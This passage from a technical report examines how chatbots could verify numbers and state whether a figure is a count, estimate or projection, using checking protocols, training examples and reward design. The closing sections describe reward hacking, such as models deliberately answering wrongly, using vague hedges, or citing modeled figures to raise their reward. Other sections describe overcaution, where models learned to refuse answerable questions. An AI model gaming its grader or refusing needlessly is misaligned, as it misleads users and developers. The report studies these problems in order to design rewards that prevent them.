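| Exact | it equals the value in the claim | 5.7 for 5.7 |
| Rounded | both numbers are equal after rounding to a set number of decimals | 5.69 for 5.69201612823412, at two decimals |
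| Alias | it equals the value after a permitted change of scale | 412 thousand for 412,000 |
| Tolerance | it is close enough and the text includes a word such as "about" | "about 5.6" for 5.7, with a tolerance of 0.2 |

A tagged number gets a "verified" mark if it passes the check and a warning if it fails. If the model leaves out the tag, the number appears with no mark, and readers should treat it as unverified.

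Solatorio proves several guarantees about this procedure. Every verified number matches a claim under the chosen rules, and every correctly tagged number that matches its claim is verified. Anything the program can't check stays unverified. Stricter rules can remove marks but never add them. The model can't forge a mark by typing a check symbol, because only the display program assigns marks.

The proofs are short because each guarantee follows almost directly from how the program works. They don't cover whether the database is correct or whether the model will tag its numbers. Solatorio mentions early experiments in which models tagged them with "reasonable recall", but gives no rate.

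The meaning of a mark also depends on the rule behind it. Solatorio's introduction gives 6% in place of 5.7% as an example of a model's error. Later in the paper, a tagged 6 is accepted for the same value because the rule allows rounding to a whole number. Either treatment can be reasonable, depending on the purpose, but a reader who sees only the mark doesn't know which rule the developer chose.

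All four rules compare values, so they can't detect a wrong status. Suppose a claim contains the IMF's October 2025 projection for Germany, and a chatbot writes, "Germany's economy grew by 0.2% in 2025." The number matches exactly, so the program marks it as verified, even though the sentence states a projection as fact. The tolerance rule also checks the text for a word such as "about", but that isn't a status flag.

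The program can also pass the opposite mistake, calling a figure projected when it isn't. In Solatorio's example from the Philippines, the program put a warning on "projected to be 5.69%" only because the exact rule doesn't allow rounding. If the developer had allowed rounding to two decimals, the program would have marked the number as verified despite the mistaken word "projected".

Solatorio says the protocol checks only numbers, and he warns that users may take the marks to cover the whole statement. That risk is serious for a figure's status, because a reader who might wonder where a bare 0.2% came from has less reason to ask when it is marked "verified".

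### Adding status to the check

The metadata in a claim could include a status code. A stricter rule would then verify a number only if the value matches and the wording suits the code. This rule is proposed here and is not part of Solatorio's protocol, and nobody has tested it.

In Solatorio's notation, R(t, c; Π) = 1 means that the tagged number t matches claim c under the chosen rules Π. Let s(c) be the claim's status code, w(t) the status that the words around the number convey, and L(s) the wordings acceptable for code s. The new condition is

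R′(t, c; Π) = 1 if and only if R(t, c; Π) = 1 and w(t) is in L(s(c))

A simple version of L, using the SDMX codes, could be:

| Code in the claim | Acceptable wording |
|---|---|
| A | a plain statement, or the producer's own description, such as "survey estimate" |
| E | "estimated" or "modeled" |
| I | a statement that the receiving agency estimated or filled in the value |
| F | "projected" or "forecast" |
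| P | "provisional" or "preliminary" |
| blank or _U | none, so the number stays unverified |

The last row follows Solatorio's principle that anything the program can't check stays unverified. This differs from SDMX, which lets software read a blank as A.

The two conditions give different results when the number is right but the status is wrong. The Philippine example in the table assumes a claim with code A and a rule that allows two decimals.

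| Statement | Value check only | Value and status check |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's economy grew by 0.2% in 2025. | verified | unverified |
| The IMF projected that Germany's economy would grow by 0.2% in 2025. | verified | verified |
| The IMF projected that Germany's economy would grow by 0.3% in 2025. | unverified | unverified |
| The Philippines' growth in 2024 is projected to be 5.69%. | verified | unverified |

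R′ only adds a requirement to R, so it can remove marks but can't add one to a number that fails R. Solatorio's guarantees about values therefore still hold for every number that R′ verifies.

Checking a figure's status is less reliable than checking its value, because software can compare two numbers exactly but can misread a sentence. A search for the word "projected" would accept "Germany's economy grew by 0.2%, more than the projected 0.1%", even though that sentence states the 0.2% as fact. A language model would probably read that sentence correctly, but it would make other mistakes.

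Even an imperfect reader could help a great deal. Suppose a chatbot correctly copies 200 projections but labels only 100 of them as projections. The original check verifies all 200, so half of the verified numbers are projections stated as fact. Now suppose the program recognizes 90% of the proper labels and wrongly sees a label in 5% of the other answers. It verifies

0.90 × 100 + 0.05 × 100 = 95 numbers

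Only 5 of the 95, or about 5%, are projections stated as fact. The cost is that 10 properly labeled projections lose their mark.

The display program could add the label itself, as in "0.2% (IMF projection, October 2025)", without reading the sentence. The label would come straight from the claim, so the model could not omit or change it. The label might clash with the sentence, for instance if the model wrote that the economy "grew by 0.2% (IMF projection, October 2025)", but the reader could still see that the number was a projection. This design is more dependable than checking the wording, and a developer could build it first and add the wording check later.

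Both designs depend on the code in the claim. If an estimate lost its E and a later database recorded it as A, the program would verify a statement that didn't call the figure an estimate. Solatorio suggests an optional digital signature, which could show that nobody had changed the claim since the agency issued it. If the signature covered the metadata, it could also show that the status code was unchanged, but it couldn't correct a code that was wrong when the agency signed it.

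The SDMX codes also can't separate a count from a routine survey result, since both can be coded A. To distinguish them, the claim would need another field for the method, with values such as "count", "survey" and "model". For datasets that use one method throughout, such as PLACES, the agency would fill it in only once.

Proof-Carrying Numbers doesn't yet cover numbers that a chatbot calculates itself. Solatorio proposes having the program repeat such a calculation from the original claims. The program could then give the result the same label as the input furthest from observation, such as the projected population used to calculate a death rate.

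## Can training make a model state a figure's status unprompted?

No one appears to have published an attempt to train a language model to say, without being asked, whether its figures are counts, estimates or projections. The closest work trains models to name the document behind a fact or to show how sure they are of an answer. Its results suggest that adding status codes to the training text would have little effect by itself. Question-and-answer examples should have more effect, provided that many of them contain counts with no status flag.

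### Labels in the training text

When software turns a statistical table into text, it can write out the status code in words beside each value. The IMF's entry for Germany would then read "2025: 0.2%, projected in October 2025" instead of "2025: 0.2%". A single note above the table would take less space, but a model might not connect it with each value.

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) met this problem in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, where the label was the document a fact came from. They wrote 100,000 short documents about invented people, gave each an identifier, and continued training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on all of them. They then used half of the documents to teach it to answer questions and cite the identifier, and tested it on the other half. It did badly when the identifier appeared once, at the beginning or end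 of a document. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model's first-choice identifier was right for 47.3% of the questions it had answered correctly. The team attributes this to a single identifier becoming linked to the document as a whole and not to each fact. Repeating the identifier made the training text about 80% longer.

Real documents were much harder. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on a collection that included Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers, using titles as identifiers. On questions about the papers, 0.6% of the model's citations were right without such training, 2.4% when the title followed the text, and 2.5% when it followed each fact. The share rose to 32.6% only when the team added generated questions and answers that used the titles.

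Figure status should be easier to learn than titles, because there are only about half a dozen kinds of figure and table rows are nearly as regular as Khalifa's invented biographies. But users' questions don't look like table rows, so a model could memorize which rows are labeled "projected" and still leave the word out of its answers. Huang and colleagues saw a similar gap when they simply repeated the same documents more often. The model got better at naming a document from its full text (from 27.0% to 74.6%) but slightly worse at naming it after answering a question (from 7.8% to 6.0%). With the generated questions, it reached 95.2% and 54.2%.

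Another method, metadata conditioning, puts information about a document before its text. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) began each web page with its site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. A model with 1.6 billion parameters matched the average test score of one trained without the addresses while using 33% less text. Replacing each site's address with a random string worked just as well, so the benefit came from marking which pages shared a site.

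This method doesn't teach a model to write the label, because the team didn't train the model to predict the address. The method might still influence wording. The model scored 7.3 points higher on commonsense questions when the team put a trivia site's address before them than when it used the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. A developer could try putting a statistical agency's address before a user's question to get the agency's more careful phrasing.

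Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, also tried putting labels after the text, where the model had to predict them. A coarse, three-level quality label gave no benefit before the text, but putting it after the text let the model reach the same score with about 20% less training text. A status code is also a coarse label, so the end looks like the better position for it. However, the team measured general ability, not whether the model wrote accurate labels.

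*MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) reports the closest parallel to a paired status test. The test asked the same question about two countries with different answers, such as which agency publishes the census, and checked whether the model's preferred answer switched. With the country's name in the prompt, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on text with source and country labels switched correctly for 24.1% of pairs, compared with 21.4% for a model of the same size trained without the labels. Labeling the training text therefore added less than three percentage points to the result from naming the country in the prompt alone.

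Labels in front of the text can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that they weaken a model's ability to work out from a short passage what kind of text it is reading. This could affect how a model handles a one-line question about asthma. Gao and colleagues found that a model trained only on pages with addresses did much worse without them, averaging 50.3 against 55.7 for ordinary training. They solved this by using pages without addresses for the last 10% of training.

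### Generating examples from coded databases

Agencies' databases already contain what a developer needs to write training examples. Software picks a value, reads its status code and description, and fills in a question and a model answer:

| Database entry | Question | Answer to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Norvale, 2023, 412 deaths, counted from death certificates | How many people died in Norvale in 2023? | 412 people died in Norvale in 2023. |
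| Norvale, 2023, 412 deaths, estimated by a statistical model | How many people died in Norvale in 2023? | An estimated 412 people died in Norvale in 2023. |
| Germany, 2025, growth of 0.2%, forecast | How fast did Germany's economy grow in 2025? | In October 2025, the IMF projected growth of 0.2%. |
| Miami-Dade, 2022, asthma, 9.0%, modeled | How common is asthma in Miami-Dade? | CDC estimates with a statistical model that 9.0% of adults had asthma in 2022. |

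The Norvale examples must include the table row in the prompt because Norvale is invented, and the model can work out the right answer only from the row. Examples without a table should use real figures. SDMX's code A covers both counts and routine survey results, so a person has to sort the datasets that use it before the software can write any answers.

A language model can then reword the questions and answers so they don't all sound alike. To keep the cost down, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write a starter set, trained a small model on it to produce the rest, and discarded the 5% or so with invalid titles. Their generated text was seven times as long as the original documents, and citations were still improving at 16 times the length. For statistics, software should insert the number and its status and check that the rewording preserves both.

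The unflagged counts in the training examples matter as much as the flagged estimates. A model that can't tell counts from estimates will copy the proportions in its training examples, so if 90% of them carry a flag, it will tend to flag about 90% of all figures. Equal numbers of counts and estimates are a sensible start, with percentages and whole numbers in both groups.

Google's DataGemma, described in *Knowing When to Ask* (2024), is the closest precedent involving statistics. According to VentureBeat, Google's researchers trained it to accompany a statistic it writes with a query describing that statistic, and software uses the query to compare the number with Data Commons. Gemini 1.5 helped write the training examples, according to *DataGemma*, an online summary. Examples can therefore teach a model to add something to its figures unprompted, although DataGemma adds a way to check the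 value rather than a statement of the figure's status.

Examples can also make a model too cautious. In *TruthRL* (2025), Wei, Yang and colleagues asked two small models each training question 256 times. Where a model was never right, they trained it to answer "I don't know". They compared this with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a false answer. The table gives averages over four sets of questions that the models answered from memory:

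| Model | Training | Correct | False | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none added | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | examples | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | none added | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | examples | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Qwen lost more than half of its correct answers when trained on the examples. The reward removed nearly as many false answers and kept most of the correct ones. When a model is trained to state a figure's status, the equivalent of refusing too often is hedging every figure, so a reward is worth adding once the examples have taught the model what a flag looks like.

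### Choosing the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A simple reward for status, with every figure treated as either modeled or counted, is:

| | The figure is modeled | The figure is a count |
|---|---|---|
| The answer flags it | +1 | −c |
| The answer doesn't flag it | −1 | 0 |

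The developer chooses c, the penalty for a false flag. Let p be the probability, given what the model knows, that the figure is modeled. On average, flagging earns

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−c) = p − c(1 − p)

and not flagging earns

p × (−1) + (1 − p) × 0 = −p

Flagging pays when p − c(1 − p) > −p. Collecting the terms gives p(2 + c) > c, or

p > c / (2 + c)

With c = 0 the threshold is zero, so the best policy is to flag any figure with even the slightest chance of being modeled, and the model learns to hedge on everything. With c = 2 the threshold is one half, and with c = 6 it is three quarters. The choice of c matters most for figures the model recalls from memory. When the prompt includes the status code, p is close to 0 or 1 and almost any positive penalty gives the same result.

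The mix of questions matters too. The table gives the total rewards for the earlier scoring example, in which the selective model flagged 45 of 60 modeled figures and 6 of 40 counts:

| Model's behavior | c = 0 | c = 2 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 60 | −20 | −60 |
| Flags nothing | −60 | −60 | −60 |
| Flags selectively | 30 | 18 | 12 |

With no penalty, a model that flags every figure outscores the selective model. With c = 2 the selective model wins, but a model that can't tell the figures apart still does better by flagging everything than by flagging nothing, because 60% of the figures are modeled. At c = 3, flagging everything and flagging nothing score the same, so a model can improve its score only by telling the figures apart. The same is true at c = 2 if half the figures are modeled and half are counts.

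### From the formula to the trained model

The threshold describes what a perfectly rational model would do, but training may not produce such a model, as Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. They studied a similar reward, with +1 for a correct answer, a penalty for a wrong one and 0 for declining. Within ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering questions it could still solve. In their analysis, this happens only if answering every question loses points on average, which makes the model less likely to answer even questions it can solve. A reward for flags could similarly push a model toward never flagging or always flagging. Rewarding the two habits equally should remove that pressure.

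Their other finding concerns a common way of comparing answers. Many developers subtract the average reward of a group of answers and divide by the group's standard deviation. Suppose only one answer in a group of eight has a flag. If the figure is modeled, the flagged answer earns 1 and the others −1. If it is a count, the flagged answer earns −c and the others 0. After the adjustment, the flagged answer's score is

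+√7 ≈ +2.65 for a modeled figure and −√7 ≈ −2.65 for a count

whatever the value of c, as long as it is above zero. While flags are rare, training therefore behaves as if the threshold were one half, even if the developer set c = 6 to get three quarters. With c = 2 the intended threshold is one half anyway.

Rare flags also slow learning down, because training can only reinforce a flag that the model has written. If the model flags 2% of its answers, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one flag is

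1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 15%

In the other 85% of groups, the model gets no sign that flagging would have been better. This is another reason to begin with examples.

A developer might prefer to set the threshold in the prompt instead of fixing it in training. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attempt to do this for refusals. During training, the prompt specified how confident the model had to be before answering, and the penalty for errors varied to match. The trained model refused about equally often whatever threshold the prompt specified. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty gives a developer only one trade-off between accuracy and the number of questions answered.

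Che and colleagues recommend having the model always report a probability and applying the threshold after training. For figure status, the model would attach to each number a probability q that the number is modeled. With y = 1 for a modeled figure and y = 0 for a count, the reward is −(q − y)². Its average,

−[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

is highest when q = p, so the model does best by reporting its honest estimate. The program that displays the answer could then add the flag whenever q is above the chosen threshold, and the developer could change the threshold without training the model again.

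### Why confidence training isn't enough

Several teams already use rewards of this kind to make models state how likely their answers are to be correct. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had Qwen2.5-7B give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward was

(1 if correct, otherwise 0) − (q − 1 if correct, otherwise q)²

They trained it on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after training that rewarded only correct answers. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% against 63.0%. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses a similar squared-error score when training on examples, and *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic score as the reward.

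This training does not teach figure status, because "correct" only means that the answer matches the reference. Suppose a model remembers the IMF's 0.2% for Germany and is 98% confident that it has the right number. "Germany grew by 0.2%" and "the IMF projected growth of 0.2%" both match the reference value, so both earn

1 − (0.98 − 1)² = 0.9996

The model can be right to be confident in a projection, and the reward gives it no incentive to mention that the number is a projection. The scoring method is still useful, but the developer has to score whether the figure is modeled instead of whether the answer is correct, using labels from databases that code figures as modeled or measured.

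### Would database access be enough?

Training a model to state a figure's status is unnecessary when the chatbot looks the figure up in a database and a display program prints the status label. The lookup also returns the latest edition of the figure, which training cannot guarantee.

Most chatbots, however, answer in free prose, where the label appears only if the model includes it. The models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested all had the source text in the prompt, yet some left out its stated limits far more often than others. Since every model had the text, the difference must have another cause, which might be preference training.

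Wei and colleagues provide a direct comparison of access and training, although for false answers and not for missing flags:

| False answers, average of four question sets | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, no added training | 61.4% | 53.1% |
| With retrieved documents, no added training | 46.5% | 54.1% |
| With retrieved documents and reward training | 14.6% | 18.8% |

Retrieved documents helped Qwen somewhat and Llama not at all, while the reward made a large difference to both. These are small models from 2024, and current models use documents much better, so training may have a smaller gap to close today.

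Instructions are cheaper than training, and Webb's expert notes improved Claude's handling of uncertainty without any training. A developer should try instructions first and count how often the model wrongly flags a valid figure, since the checklist in Pradhan and Goley's experiment also made some models distrust valid statistics. Training makes most sense where instructions make the model hedge on everything or where the chatbot often answers from memory. The methods can also be combined. Huang and colleagues found that using both remembered and retrieved citations generally did best, because the remembered ones helped when the search results were poor.

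### Transfer to new subjects

A model trained on health and employment figures will also get questions about crime or energy. If the prompt includes a figure's status code, the model can report it the same way for every subject, so this part of the training has a good chance of carrying over. When the model answers from memory, training can teach it to mention a figure's status, but it still needs to know how each agency produced its numbers. Training examples that require a status the model doesn't know teach it to guess.

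To prevent this, a developer could use Wei and colleagues' check by asking the model many times, before training, whether a figure is modeled. If the model never answers correctly, the example answer should say that the figure's status is unknown.

Confidence training transfers only partly to unfamiliar questions. On six sets of questions unlike those in training, the model that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA had a gap of 0.21 between confidence and accuracy, seven times as large as on HotpotQA. That was still much smaller than the 0.46 gap after ordinary reward training. A version for mathematics, whose training began with 500 worked examples, had the most accurate confidence on unfamiliar subjects but gave noticeably fewer correct answers there. A test of status training should therefore use whole agencies and subjects that were left out of training, and check that the model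 still gets its numbers right.

### Gaming the grader

A model can also raise its reward in ways the developer didn't intend. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, studied rewards that make it profitable to answer wrongly on purpose. Suppose the reward is only −(q − 1)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. A model with a 70% chance of being right does best by stating 0.7, which earns on average

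−(0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49) = −0.21

A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer with near-zero confidence loses almost nothing. Adding a point for correct answers raises the score for honest answering to 0.49 and removes the incentive to cheat. Tan and colleagues found that models learned to give deliberately wrong answers on standard question sets when the reward allowed it.

The reward for flags has a similar weakness. A correctly flagged estimate gets 1, but a correctly unflagged count gets 0. For a question about pandemic deaths, a model could therefore get a higher reward by citing WHO's modeled excess deaths than the reported count, even if the user wanted the count. It could also do better by giving no figure if refusals get 0, since with c = 2 and p = 0.5, flagging and not flagging both average −0.5.

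Adding one point to both outcomes for counts solves both problems. With c = 2, the model then earns +1 for treating a figure correctly and −1 for a mistake, whether the figure is an estimate or a count. The threshold remains one half, because the difference in reward between flagging and not flagging hasn't changed. The better of those two choices never earns less than 0 on average, so refusing has no advantage.

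The model can also earn credit with a vague flag. If the grader only looks for the word "estimated", the model can write "counted or estimated" every time, or end each answer with a note that some figures may be estimates. The grader should give credit only for a flag that marks a particular number as either a count or an estimate. It should also check the value, or the model could earn full marks for calling an invented number a modeled estimate.

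A batch-level check could catch blanket hedging early. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes one for refusals, which lowers the reward for refusing when a model refuses too often across a batch of questions. The developer of a status reward knows how many figures in each batch are modeled and can compare that with how many the model flags, without reading the answers. If 50 of 100 figures are modeled and the model flags 90 as modeled, at least 40 of the flags are false.
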